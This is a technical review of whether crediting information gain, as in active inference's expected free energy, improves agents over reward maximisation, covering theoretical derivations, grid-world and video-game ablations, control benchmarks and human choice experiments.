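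To fix this, they set the bonus to the square root of the information gain about the transition probabilities, multiplied by the range of future values and a logarithmic factor. The bonus then shrinks at the same rate as the error, and regret grows with the square root of the number of steps. But the regret bound they prove is no better than those for ordinary optimistic methods, and it is worse than that of Bayes-UCBVI, a version of Bayes-UCB for MDPs, when actions can lead to many different states. So if the reward function stays the same, correctly scaled information gain explores reliably but has no proven advantage over counting visits.

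### Information for goals not yet known

Information may also be useful for goals the agent does not have yet. If the robot's owner might ask for the prize tomorrow, looking today could help even though nothing depends on it now. A reward maximiser can account for this if it knows how likely the request is. If the probability is 0.2, the look is worth 0.2 × r/2, or 0.1r. Information gain can be calculated without that probability, which is an advantage when nobody can predict the future goals.

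Reinforcement learning researchers study this situation as reward-free exploration, in which the agent first explores without any reward and then has to find a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward function it receives. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, establish a tight lower bound on how much experience this takes. According to Kandemir and Çelikok, the number of episodes needed to prepare for every possible goal grows with the square of the number of states, but it grows only in proportion to the number of states if the goal will come from a modest list fixed in advance.

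Kandemir and Çelikok also identify a case where information gain does better than Bayes-UCBVI, a leading reward-based method. Before each episode, an adversary looks at the agent's data and chooses a new goal for the agent. Bayes-UCBVI is accurate for any goal fixed beforehand, but the adversary can pick goals for which the data happen to be misleading, and the method's regret then grows almost in proportion to the number of episodes. The square-root version of information gain doesn't depend on the goal, so it protects the agent against all goals at once, and its regret still grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

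Even without an adversary, an agent's goals may depend on its own experience, as when an animal's preferred body weight drifts with what it has been eating. But the advantage is only over methods that fit their bonus to one particular goal. An older family of reinforcement learning methods gives the same kind of protection by allowing for errors in all the transition probabilities together. An ordinary optimistic method based on visit counts also keeps its usual guarantee if the goals change from episode to episode but do not depend on the agent's data.

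## Whether information seeking follows from minimising free energy

Reinforcement learning researchers usually add exploration bonuses to an agent's objective. Advocates of active inference say their agents need no such bonus, because curiosity follows from a single principle, minimising free energy. If they are right, that principle determines whether an agent should get credit for gaining information and how much.

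### From present to future free energy

The argument begins with the free energy principle, which holds that everything about an organism, including whatever determines its plans, changes to keep its variational free energy low. An organism that expected to follow plans that raise its free energy would act on that expectation and violate the principle, so it must expect to follow plans that keep free energy low. Because it cannot yet observe the future, it has to average free energy over the observations it predicts, and this average is supposed to be the expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues call this argument a reductio ad absurdum. In their 2025 paper, Friston and colleagues still introduce planning by giving the agent a prior belief that it will follow paths with low expected free energy.

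The last step is doubtful because variational free energy depends on a belief and an observation, and there is more than one way to average it over future observations.

### Systems that keep to a steady state

A later justification comes from physics. Some systems keep to a steady state, in which their condition varies from moment to moment but the share of time they spend in each condition stays the same in the long run. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) defines the expected free energy, G, of such a system as the divergence of a forecast of its condition from this long-run distribution, plus the entropy of the system's own states. The divergence is zero once the system has settled, and the paper concludes that a system approaching its steady state can be described as minimising G.

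That conclusion is too strong, because the entropy can grow by more than the divergence shrinks as the system settles. Suppose a system spends 90 per cent of its time in one state and 10 per cent in another, and that its surroundings have already settled and don't affect it. If it starts in the common state, G rises from 0.11 nats to 0.33 as it settles.

In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston also reasons in reverse, starting from a chosen long-run distribution, which acts as the agent's preferences, and deriving behaviour that leads to it. This is a way to design an agent, but it isn't evidence that existing agents work that way. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* assumes the steady state and claims only that systems reaching one will "look as if" they respond to opportunities to learn. The *Walkthrough* likewise describes the free energy principle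 as an interpretation of a system's behaviour that makes no specific predictions about it.

### A derivation without a steady state

*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) drops the steady-state assumption and applies the free energy principle to whole paths through time. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give a short derivation of this kind in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*. They mainly assume that the agent is "precise", meaning that a full description of what happens in the outside world determines everything the agent observes and does.

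Let a be the agent's future actions, and let s and o be the complete paths of outside states and observations, all given the past. Bayes' rule says that

−ln P(a) = ln P(o, s | a) − ln P(a | o, s) − ln P(o, s)

The next step is to average this over the futures that could follow a. Because s determines both o and a, the probabilities P(o | s, a) and P(a | o, s) are 1 and their logarithms vanish, leaving

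−ln P(a) = E[ln P(s | a) − ln P(o, s)]

The right-hand side is the formula for expected free energy, with P(o, s) in place of the biased model. The most probable actions therefore have the lowest expected free energy.

P(o, s), which Da Costa and colleagues interpret as the agent's preferences, is the distribution of futures before anyone knows what the agent will do, so it already reflects the agent's habits. The equation holds for any precise agent, whether or not it seeks information. If a robot reads its beacon one time in a hundred and otherwise drives straight off, reading has an expected free energy of 4.61 nats and driving off has 0.01. The penalty for ambiguity makes no difference, because in this derivation the outside path fixes the observations and leaves no noise. The result shows that the formula can describe an agent's behaviour, which is much weaker than showing that agents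 seek information.

The paper also compares agents in a two-step T-maze. One upper arm pays $1,000 per step, the other costs $1,000 per step, and a cue at the bottom shows which is which. The active inference agent visits the cue and then collects $1,000. Da Costa and colleagues have their reward maximiser pick its first move at random, reasoning that every location has an expected reward of zero, so a quarter of the time it wastes that move by staying put.

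This reward maximiser looks only one step ahead. One that planned both steps would value staying put at nothing, and visiting the cue or trying either arm at $1,000 on average. It would be indifferent between the cue's certain $1,000 and an arm's even chance of $2,000 or nothing. An agent that preferred the cue would differ from it in attitude to risk rather than in curiosity.

### The term that changes sign

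In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues examine the original argument. They say that a proper extension of variational free energy into the future should keep two of its properties: it should compare the agent's updated belief with its model, and it should never be less than the surprise. They call the quantity that does this the free energy of the future. Here it is beside the expected free energy:

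free energy of the future = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln P̃(o, s)]

expected free energy = E[ln Q(s | plan) − ln P̃(o, s)]

Only the first term differs. The free energy of the future uses the belief the agent would hold after the observation, as variational free energy does, while the expected free energy uses the forecast from before it. The average difference between the two is the expected information gain, so

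expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain

Millidge and colleagues conclude that the credit for information is in the expected free energy by construction and does not come from variational inference. They then separate the goal from the information in each formula:

free energy of the future = −E[ln P̃(o | s)] + information gain

expected free energy = −E[ln C(o)] − information gain

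The first quantity includes a penalty for learning. Variational free energy includes the same penalty, which makes up 0.19 of the 0.69 nats for the corridor robot's first reading. The penalty is harmless in perception, because the reading has already arrived and the penalty only stops the belief from moving further than the evidence justifies. But an agent choosing what to observe can avoid the penalty by not making an observation.

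Suppose the robot can tune its receiver to the beacon, tune it to a dead channel that shows "left" or "right" at random, or switch it off and see a blank display. Its preferences assign a probability of 1/3 each to "left", "right" and blank. With no goal to bias the observation probabilities, the free energy of the future is the entropy of the display.

| Receiver | Information gain | Free energy of the future | Expected free energy |
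|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Dead channel | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |

If the robot minimises the free energy of the future, it switches its receiver off, which is the dark-room problem again. If it minimises expected free energy instead, it tunes to the beacon. The beacon has a lower expected free energy than the other two settings, even though the expected surprise under the preferences is 1.10 nats for all three. Unlike variational free energy, expected free energy is therefore not an upper bound on surprise. When inference is accurate, expected free energy is below the expected surprise, and an agent can lower it by widening that gap.

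The signs are opposite partly because the two split formulas use different biased models. In the first, the designer biases the probability of an observation given the state, and in the second, its overall probability. If both use the second kind of model, the free energy of the future becomes −E[ln C(o)], which has no information term. The robot would then be indifferent between the three settings. The critique therefore establishes that minimising free energy in the future doesn't imply any credit for information. Whether it implies a penalty depends on which probability the designer biases.

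A robot using this version would still seek information in practice. Minimising −E[ln C(o)] maximises expected reward, so with closed-loop planning the robot would take readings that increase its expected reward overall. Millidge and colleagues suspect something similar, suggesting that deriving the best exploration would require a model of several connected steps and of how the agent learns.

### The free energy of the expected future

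Their own proposal starts from a different idea, that an agent should make the future it predicts resemble the future it wants. The free energy of the expected future is the divergence between the two:

KL[Q(o, s | plan) ‖ P̃(o, s)]

In Millidge and colleagues' formula, the agent forecasts with an accurate model and represents its goals with a biased copy of that model. The formula becomes variational free energy when an observation is already known and the agent's preferences don't distort its reading of the present. One quantity could then serve for both perception and planning, whereas using expected free energy for planning requires a separate quantity for perception. Millidge and colleagues say one could argue from this that the free energy principle requires their formula, but they leave open which quantity, if any, it requires.

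The new quantity contains the same information gain as expected free energy, and they infer that agents minimising either will explore identically. But it equals the expected free energy minus the ambiguity, so it also rewards noise. With the biased model used for expected free energy above, it reduces to the risk over observations, KL[Q(o | plan) ‖ C(o)]. The robot's three settings then score 0.41 for the beacon, 0.41 for the dead channel and 1.10 for switching off. The robot therefore prefers a varied display, whether or not it is informative. In the gamble with a faulty screen, an agent minimising the new quantity would take the risky action, whereas one minimising expected free energy narrowly prefers the safe one.

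### Which formula has a justification

Champion and colleagues asked which published formula for expected free energy is the definition from which the others follow. They found four in use. Two are the equivalent splits of G given earlier, with risk measured over observations. The third measures risk over states and is never lower than the first two. It equals the fourth, which combines the entropy of future states with an average log-preference over states and observations together.

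The only derivation they found from a more basic assumption is in a 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. It assumes that the agent will reach its preferred distribution of states, and it leads to risk over states plus ambiguity. If that is the definition, the formula containing information gain is a lower bound on it, and minimising a lower bound does not necessarily minimise the quantity it bounds. If the formula containing information gain is the definition, all four formulas can be related to it, but that formula has no known justification.

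The difference affects whether the robot seeks information. The robot has six possible states, because the charger can be at either end and the receiver can have any of three settings. If the robot likes all six equally, its preferences for the three displays are 1/3 each, as before. The formula with information gain still favours the beacon. But risk over states plus ambiguity is 1.60 for the beacon, 1.79 for the dead channel and 1.10 for switching off, so a robot that minimises the justified formula leaves its receiver off. That formula penalises the beacon's noise and gives no credit for learning where the charger is, so even a noiseless beacon would only tie with switching off.

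### Adding epistemic priors

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries tried to close the gap from the other side. In their June 2026 paper, Nuijten and colleagues keep ordinary variational free energy as the objective and change the model instead. They multiply it by a preference distribution over states and three extra factors, the epistemic priors:

p₁(plan) ∝ exp(H[q(s | plan)])

p₂(s) ∝ exp(−E[H[q(o | s, θ)]])

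p₃(o, s) ∝ exp(KL[q(θ | o, s) ‖ q(θ | s)])

Here q is the distribution that the agent is computing over its plans, future states, future observations and unknown parameters θ. Proposition 1 says that, if q factorises as q(o, θ | s) q(s | plan) q(plan), the free energy of the enlarged model is

F[q] = E[G(plan)] + KL[q ‖ model] + constant

where G is risk over states plus ambiguity minus novelty, and the model in the second term is the original one. That term is a penalty for beliefs about the future that depart from the original model.

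The first prior favours plans that could lead to many different states. In the gamble, it makes the risky action twice as probable as the safe one before the agent considers its preferences. The second prior favours states with predictable observations. It gives a state whose readings are wrong one time in five 0.61 times the weight of a state whose readings are never wrong. The third favours observations that give the agent information about θ. It doubles the weight of an observation that settles which of two equally likely values θ has.

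This third prior can produce the curiosity that risk over states plus ambiguity lacked, provided the designer treats the unknown fact as a parameter. If the charger's position is part of θ, a perfect beacon gives the robot 0.69 nats of novelty and scores better than a blank display. The real beacon still scores worse than the blank display, because it gives only 0.19 nats of novelty and adds 0.50 nats of ambiguity.

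Nuijten and colleagues tested the priors in a T-maze with a perfectly reliable cue. With the priors, the agent visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. Without them, it never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time. The researchers conclude that the priors are necessary as well as sufficient for the information gathering that distinguishes active inference. But their planners let later actions depend only on the agent's location, not on what the cue has revealed, so a planner without the priors cannot plan to use the cue's information. A closed-loop planner that predicted its own future beliefs would visit the cue without the priors, because doing so would increase its expected reward.

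### Are the epistemic priors really priors?

One reason for doubt is that the priors depend on q, the result of the inference. Nuijten and colleagues say this is unavoidable because the value of an observation depends on how it would change beliefs. The agent must therefore find a q that is consistent with the priors that q generates. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) notes that the proof of an earlier version gives no procedure for doing this. In the 2026 tests, standard optimisation found a solution, though not always quickly. In the T-maze, the free energy seemed to have settled after about 500 optimisation steps, but the agent needed about 1,500 before it reliably went to the cue.

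The "constant" in Proposition 1 also depends on q. To be a probability distribution, each prior must be divided by a total that depends on q. In the gamble, the logarithm of that total for the first prior is 1.10 when the agent believes the coin is fair and 0.89 when it believes the good side has a probability of 0.88. The term is constant only if the forecasts for each plan are fixed. Leaving the priors unnormalised makes the equation exact, but they are then weights rather than probabilities.

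The more serious objection is that Nuijten and colleagues chose the priors to produce the result. They state that they constructed the priors so that the free energy would split into expected free energy and a penalty. The same method could produce almost any objective, because multiplying a model by exp(−X) adds the average of X to its free energy. For example, reversing the sign in the exponent of the third prior would give an agent that avoids learning about θ while still minimising variational free energy. Proposition 1 therefore shows that planning by expected free energy can be written as variational inference, but not that variational inference leads to it.

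The result is still useful to engineers because it lets them apply the approximations that have made variational inference practical in large problems. But designers choose to include the credit for information in the objective, much as they would add an exploration bonus in reinforcement learning. This choice is easier to see in the entropy terms that Nuijten and colleagues later used instead of the priors.

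### What depends on the answer

An agent that minimises a given formula behaves the same way whether the formula comes from physics or from a designer's judgement. Millidge and colleagues say that their analysis does not argue directly against using expected free energy as an objective. The dispute is about information that the agent may never use, and it does not affect the information that a closed-loop planner gathers to gain reward.

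The answer affects how much freedom a designer has. If the free energy principle required the formula with information gain, a nat of information would always offset a nat of log-preference, however much the agent had already learned. Designers could use β to change the weight of information relative to reward, but they would have no reason to let that weight vary with experience. If the information-gain term is a design choice, they can change its form as well as its weight, as Kandemir and Çelikok did by taking the square root of the information gain.

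## Results of running both kinds of agent on the same tasks

Experiments can test whether giving actions credit for the information they provide improves performance, but an active inference agent and a reward maximiser may score differently because of their objectives, world models or planning methods. An experiment has to keep the world model and planning method the same to compare the objectives. Conclusions about reward maximisation in general also depend on testing one of the best reward maximisers available.

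### Five planners in three grid worlds

In a June 2026 paper, Nuijten and colleagues classified planners by the entropy terms they add to free energy. They also ran an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one part of a system at a time. The planners they tested share a world model and differ mainly in those entropy terms. They ran each planner for 1,000 episodes on each of three tasks in which the agent doesn't know the layout at the start.

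In Frozen Lake, the agent has 15 steps to cross a four-by-four grid of ice to the opposite corner without falling into either of two holes. It slips on one move in ten. It knows 15 possible layouts, and it senses every cell, though less reliably at a distance. If it uses one step to scan, almost every reading is correct for the rest of the episode.

In RockSample, three rocks lie in known places on a four-by-four grid, and each is equally likely to be good or bad. Sampling a good rock gives a reward of 2, sampling a bad one gives −3, and leaving the grid gives 1. The agent can also check a rock from anywhere. The reading is always correct when the agent is on the rock, and correct three times in four from two cells away.

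In Wumpus World, the agent has 16 steps to reach gold while avoiding four pits and a monster called the wumpus. It knows 25 possible layouts and picks up noisy signs of danger from neighbouring cells. Scanning makes these signs less noisy, but only for one step.

| Planner | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
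| Expected reward | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier active inference method, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend at most about 3 percentage points either side of the success rates, so chance cannot explain the large gaps.

Which information terms matter depends on what a scan does. In Frozen Lake, a scan makes all later observations less noisy, so the penalty for ambiguity is enough to make an agent scan. The earlier method, which has that penalty but gives no credit for novelty, did as well as the full planner there. In the other two tasks, a check or scan improves only one reading, so only the credit for novelty makes it attractive.

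In Wumpus World, the risk-minimising planner closed about half the gap between the expected-reward planner and the full one, although it gets no credit for learning the layout. Its objective favours varied next states, and in the two episodes that Nuijten and colleagues illustrate, this planner wandered around the grid while the expected-reward planner stalled near the start. Some of the advantage over the expected-reward planner in this task may therefore come from moving around more.

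### The reward maximiser missing from the ablation

In RockSample, the expected-reward planner always went straight to the exit and collected the reward of 1. This is the right choice given how it plans, because sampling an unchecked rock has an expected reward of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. The planner also holds its belief about the rocks fixed while it looks ahead, so its plans leave out the possibility that a check would lead it to sample a rock it would otherwise leave.

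A reward maximiser that plans over its future beliefs would check the rocks. If it checks while standing on a rock, it can collect 2 half the time and skip the rock otherwise, so the check adds 1 to its expected reward. Even from two cells away, a check adds 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 3) = 0.375. Steps carry no penalty, and the 25-step limit leaves enough time to check all three rocks, sample the good ones and leave. The agent would average 1 + 3 × 1 = 4, the highest possible expected reward.

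The full expected free energy planner averaged 4.01, matching an ideal reward maximiser, whose expected score of 4 is the highest any objective could produce. The extra 0.01 arose because the number of good rocks varies by chance. The reward maximiser that scored 1.00 did worse because it ignores what it will learn.

POMDP solvers that maximise reward alone have long handled RockSample well. Trey Smith and Reid Simmons introduced the task in 2004 to test such solvers. In *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, Silver and Veness (2010) report an average discounted return of about 20.7 for their tree search, POMCP, on a seven-by-seven grid with eight rocks. The agent receives 10 for sampling a good rock, −10 for sampling a bad one and 10 for leaving the grid. An agent that never checked rocks could expect at most 10, because sampling unchecked rocks adds nothing on average. POMCP's score therefore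 shows that it was checking rocks, even though it received no reward for gaining information.

*Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* applies expected free energy to the same larger version and reports results similar to those of established solvers. Its tree is smaller than POMCP's because it branches only on actions, not on observations too. With 13 actions and three possible observations, a tree that branches on both has about 59,000 endpoints after three steps, while a tree of actions alone has about 2,200. Each point in the smaller tree takes more computation, which partly offsets the reduction in size. The smaller tree also doesn't represent how the agent would respond to each reading, so the method relies on the information terms in the score to make checking worthwhile.

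These results support the view that credit for information can substitute for a computationally demanding calculation, but they don't show that an agent needs a goal beyond reward to gather information. Nuijten and colleagues did not run a belief planner on Frozen Lake or Wumpus World, so we don't know how much of the gap it would close there. Their Frozen Lake model also gives scanning one-tenth the prior probability of a move, which biases every planner against scanning by 2.3 nats.

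### AXIOM against Dreamer and BBF

The grid-world agents start with hand-written probability tables. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) tested an active inference agent that, like the Dreamer agents, learns to play video games from images.

AXIOM has a four-part world model and uses no neural networks. The first part groups pixels into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. The third holds a shared collection of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. The fourth predicts the next motion and reward from each object's position, its nearest neighbour and the agent's action. Each part adds a component when the existing ones fit a new observation poorly. Every 500 frames, the agent also tries to merge components of the fourth part so that it can generalise from single events.

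At every step, AXIOM plans open-loop by simulating 512 action sequences, each 32 steps long. It scores each sequence by predicted reward plus 0.1 times the expected information gain about its model, then takes the first action of the best one.

Heins and colleagues built ten games for the test, with the help of a language model. The games use simple single-colour shapes and give rewards of 1 and −1. Each agent played each game in 10 separate runs of 10,000 steps. The baselines were DreamerV3 (the main version of Dreamer at the time) and BBF (a model-free agent designed to learn from little data). The table gives the average total reward.

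| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

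AXIOM learned much faster than the baselines in several games, especially Gold and Hunt. Its averages for the ten games add up to 712, compared with 15 for BBF and 21 for DreamerV3. Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM matched or beat both baselines in every game, but its average was lower than both baselines' averages in Cross and Drive.

The version of AXIOM without information gain allows the best comparison of objectives, because it keeps the same world model and planner but maximises only predicted reward. It had a higher average than full AXIOM in eight of the ten games, and its averages add up to 849, which makes it the strongest reward maximiser in the table.

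Heins and colleagues explain that the credit can draw the agent towards harmful events. A collision is informative at first because the agent knows little about it, so the agent collides several times. In Cross, where the player must cross a busy road, the version without the credit stopped trying after a few collisions. It got the best score in that row, −7, but did so by staying off the road. An agent with more time to play might have benefited from persisting, and Heins and colleagues expect information gain to matter more in games where rewards are harder to find.

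Changes to the world model had larger effects. Without the merging step, AXIOM's total fell to 371. Its average fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. Both tasks require the agent to apply what it learned in one part of the screen to another.

The benchmark also suits AXIOM's assumptions. The games consist of separate objects that move smoothly and interact at close range. AXIOM starts with a model built for such worlds, while BBF and DreamerV3 must learn about objects from the images. The two baselines also received smaller versions of the images. Apart from the altered AXIOM, no reinforcement learning agent in the comparison had a similar object-based model. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they designed these assumptions by hand and that more complex games will require agents to discover their own.

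The researchers extended the baseline runs to 100,000 steps in two games. In Hunt, BBF reached the score that AXIOM had achieved in 10,000 steps, while DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. In Gold, both baselines improved but levelled off below AXIOM's score.

| Agent | Parameters | Learning time per step | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | 0.3 to 1.6 million | 18 ms | 252 to 534 ms |
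| BBF | 6.5 million | 135 ms | None |
| DreamerV3 | 420 million | 221 ms | 823 ms |

AXIOM updates its small model quickly and spends most of its time planning. The longer planning time is for 512 imagined sequences, the number used in the main results. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about an hour and a half, but Heins and colleagues put a whole run at about 30 minutes for AXIOM and BBF and two and a half hours for DreamerV3. AXIOM is faster than DreamerV3 by either estimate, but it is less clear whether it is faster than BBF.

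### Distributional active inference on control tasks

Akgül and colleagues tested their agent, which learns a distribution of returns in a latent space and has no transition model, on a wider range of established benchmarks. These were 19 continuous control tasks, in which an agent sets quantities such as the forces at a robot's joints. Seven involved soft robots, seven involved simulated robots whose positions and speeds the agent could read directly, and five used camera images of such robots. The researchers repeated each image task five times and the others ten times.

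One baseline, DTD3, is the same agent without the part derived from active inference. DSAC is an established distributional agent, and DRND adds an exploration bonus. DrQ-v2 is designed for images, so it was tested only on the image tasks. The table gives each agent's average rank by final return, where 1 is best.

| Tasks | Distributional active inference | DTD3 | DSAC | DrQ-v2 | DRND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
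| Soft robots | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | – | 3.7 |
| Simulated robots, direct readings | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | – | 3.1 |
| Simulated robots, images | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The new agent had the best average rank in every group and also learned fastest by a similar measure. Ranks do not show how large the differences were, since a narrow win counts the same as a wide one. Akgül and colleagues describe the agent as clearly ahead in some of the harder tasks and comparable to the best alternative elsewhere. It took about 12 per cent more computing time than DTD3, while DSAC took 26 per cent more.

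These were strong model-free baselines, but none planned with a world model, so the test doesn't show that the agent beats the best reward maximisers of every kind. It didn't include Dreamer, for example, which can learn the same kinds of task from images.

The comparison with DTD3 isolates the combined effect of encoding states and actions into a latent space and the way the agent handles uncertainty there. A smaller experiment suggests that the encoding is important. The agent saw its position on a two-dimensional grid, but only one combination of the two coordinates affected its progress towards the reward. As the distance to the reward grew, a posterior-sampling agent and an ordinary distributional agent both began to fail, while the new agent kept reaching it. When the position could not be simplified in this way, the new agent did about as well as the ordinary distributional one.

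The objective probably did not cause the improvement, because it does not separately reward the agent for gaining information. Akgül and colleagues also got better results by adding random noise to the agent's actions than by rewarding it for varied actions. Their result is good evidence for an encoding they derived from active inference, but it does not test the effect of curiosity.

### Catching a ball with noisy sensors

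*JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark for active inference agents that deal with continuous movement. A ball falls down the screen, and the agent moves a bat sideways to catch it. The speed of the ball may be unknown, and in the hardest version the ball falls at an angle. The agent receives either a few noisy measurements or an image.

The baseline is a hand-written controller, not a reinforcement learner. It estimates where the ball will land and moves the bat towards that point. The active inference agent that receives measurements updates its beliefs in the same way as the controller, but compares up to 400 random action sequences, averaging over its uncertainty about the ball. Kaul and colleagues report that it handled high noise better than the controller when it compared enough sequences and planned far enough ahead.

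The main experiments leave information gain out of the agent's score because the agent already knows the dynamics. The score is then the expected log-preference for a collision, which is also an expected reward. The experiments therefore compare a planner that accounts for uncertainty with one that pursues the same goal using only its best estimate.

Images made the task much harder. In the hardest version, an agent given clean images of 16 by 16 pixels caught the ball in 83 per cent of 30 trials, while one given images of 64 by 64 pixels caught it in 33 per cent. With the heaviest speckled noise, the rates fell to 10 and 7 per cent. Kaul and colleagues attribute the poorer results with larger images to the neural network that extracts the ball's position, which they had trained with only light noise. But unfamiliar noise cannot explain the difference on clean images, so the network probably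 also handled larger images poorly. The image experiments required about 2.9 billion passes through the network, which took three days on four graphics processors.

In a separate demonstration, the agent again received credit for information and had to estimate an unknown amount of friction. Its estimate moved from 0.25 towards the true value of 0.35. This shows that such an agent can learn a hidden property while playing, but there was no comparison with an agent that lacked the credit.

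### Earlier comparisons and later findings

Sajid and colleagues (2019) compared active inference with two reinforcement learning agents on a small version of Frozen Lake. One used Q-learning, a model-free method that learns the expected return of each action in each state. The other was a Bayesian model-based agent that used Thompson sampling. All the agents learned to reach the goal when the goal and the hole stayed in place. When the experimenters swapped the two locations between episodes, the active inference agent recovered fastest.

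The active inference agent adapted quickly partly because its model included a hidden state for which of the two places held the goal. One unexpected outcome could be enough to change its plan, whereas a Q-learner has to revise its estimates gradually over repeated visits. Neither baseline was the strongest reward maximiser for this task. A reward maximiser that planned with the same hidden state could also adapt quickly, so the experiment is better evidence for modelling possible changes than for using expected free energy.

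AXIOM's results also depend on how its model identifies objects. When Heins and colleagues changed the objects' shapes halfway through a game, AXIOM still recognised them and performed as well as before. When they changed the colours, it treated the objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved, so its score fell for a while. The researchers could prevent this by setting it in advance to identify objects by shape.

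*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) tested an agent on continuous-control tasks, using an ensemble of neural networks as its world model. The agent minimised the free energy of the expected future, an objective that favours learning about the model's parameters. It was compared with a version that used the same model but sought only reward. In a mountain-car task that gave no reward until the car reached its goal, the full agent succeeded within a single episode. In another task with rare rewards, catching a ball in a cup, the two versions performed similarly. The full agent also learned to make a simulated animal run, a task in which rewards are frequent and exploration matters less.

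The reward-only version used the same model, so the mountain-car result shows an effect of the objective. However, reinforcement learning researchers had already been adding information gain to reward since at least 2016. Akgül and colleagues judge that attempts to apply active inference to control have mostly rederived such exploration methods, without "major practical gains in state-of-the-art RL".

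*An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Marković, Stojić and colleagues, 2021) used a simpler problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns how often each one gives a reward. It compared active inference with Bayesian versions of two strong reinforcement learning methods, upper confidence bound and optimistic Thompson sampling. Active inference did worse in the long run when the reward probabilities stayed the same, but substantially better than both methods when they changed from time to time.

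The poor long-run result fits Kandemir and Çelikok's later finding that an agent that gives information a fixed weight can permanently abandon the best option. If the payoffs keep changing, the agent's uncertainty grows again, and information becomes more valuable to it, so it has a reason to retry neglected options. The baselines were strong for unchanging payoffs, but they were not full belief planners, which could have anticipated the changes and their effect on later choices.

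### Separating the effects of objective, model and planner

The grid-world ablation, the test of AXIOM without information gain and the mountain-car experiment come closest to changing only the objective. Their results differ because exploration is more useful in some of these tasks than in others. Giving an agent credit for gaining information helps most when it must learn something before it can earn much reward and its planner cannot predict that benefit. It can lower the score when rewards are frequent and the most informative events are harmful.

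| Kind of task | Result | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward, or reward that depends on a hidden fact | Credit for information helped in the three grid worlds and in mountain car, but made little difference in catching a ball in a cup. | The objective, given planners that did not foresee their own learning. In RockSample, closed-loop planning for reward would remove the gap. |
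| Changing environment | Active inference adapted fastest in the small Frozen Lake and did best in bandits with changing payoffs. | The world model in Frozen Lake, and probably the credit for information in the bandits. |
| Frequent reward | Credit for information lowered AXIOM's average in eight of ten games. Active inference also did worse in bandits with fixed payoffs. | The objective, to the advantage of reward maximisation. |
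| High-dimensional input | AXIOM beat both baselines in most of its games, and distributional active inference had the best average rank on control from images. | The world model in AXIOM and the latent encoding in distributional active inference. |

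## Which framework predicts human choices better

Researchers also use both frameworks to explain how people choose. For this purpose, a model needs to predict what a particular person will do, including choices that lose money, but it doesn't need to earn a high reward itself.

### Fitting a model to someone's choices

The model gives each option a probability on every trial, usually by applying a softmax to the options' scores. If it gives 0.7 to the person's first choice and 0.6 to the second, the probability of the pair is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The researcher adjusts free parameters, such as the inverse temperature and the learning rate, to maximise L, the probability of the whole sequence of choices.

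Extra parameters can improve the fit just by following accidents in the data, so researchers subtract a penalty for them. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, use two standard scores:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

In these formulas, k is the number of free parameters and n is the number of choices. A lower score is better. Suppose a person makes 200 choices. One model has three parameters and a log-probability of −110, and another has five parameters and a log-probability of −106. The second model has the better AIC (222 against 226), but the first has the better BIC (235.9 against 238.5), because the BIC penalises each parameter more.

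Researchers often compare models across a group using the exceedance probability, which is the probability that one model describes more people in the population than any other model tested. In a large sample, this can be close to 1 even if a different model fits many participants better. It also covers only the models tested, so the result depends heavily on which version of reinforcement learning the researchers chose.

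### The snack lottery

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, tested whether people like varied outcomes for their own sake. Twenty students who had not eaten for at least three and a half hours rated 18 snacks, and the experimenters kept the six from the middle of each student's ranking. On each of 300 trials, the student chose between two lotteries, each containing one to four different snacks that were equally likely to be the prize. At the end, the experimenters picked one trial at random and played out the chosen lottery.

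A lottery with n snacks has an entropy of ln n. If someone likes all the snacks equally, expected utility predicts that they will choose a four-snack lottery over a one-snack lottery half the time. Adding the entropy with a weight of 1 makes the four-snack lottery four times as likely to be chosen as the one-snack lottery, a probability of 0.8. Half the trials offered lotteries with similar expected utility but different numbers of snacks.

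All 20 students tended to choose lotteries with higher expected utility, and 16 also tended to choose those with higher entropy. Schwartenbeck and colleagues then fitted two choice models that were identical except that one included an entropy term. That model scored better for 15 students. One student accounted for about two thirds of the difference in total scores, but the group comparison used a method that limits the influence of such outliers.

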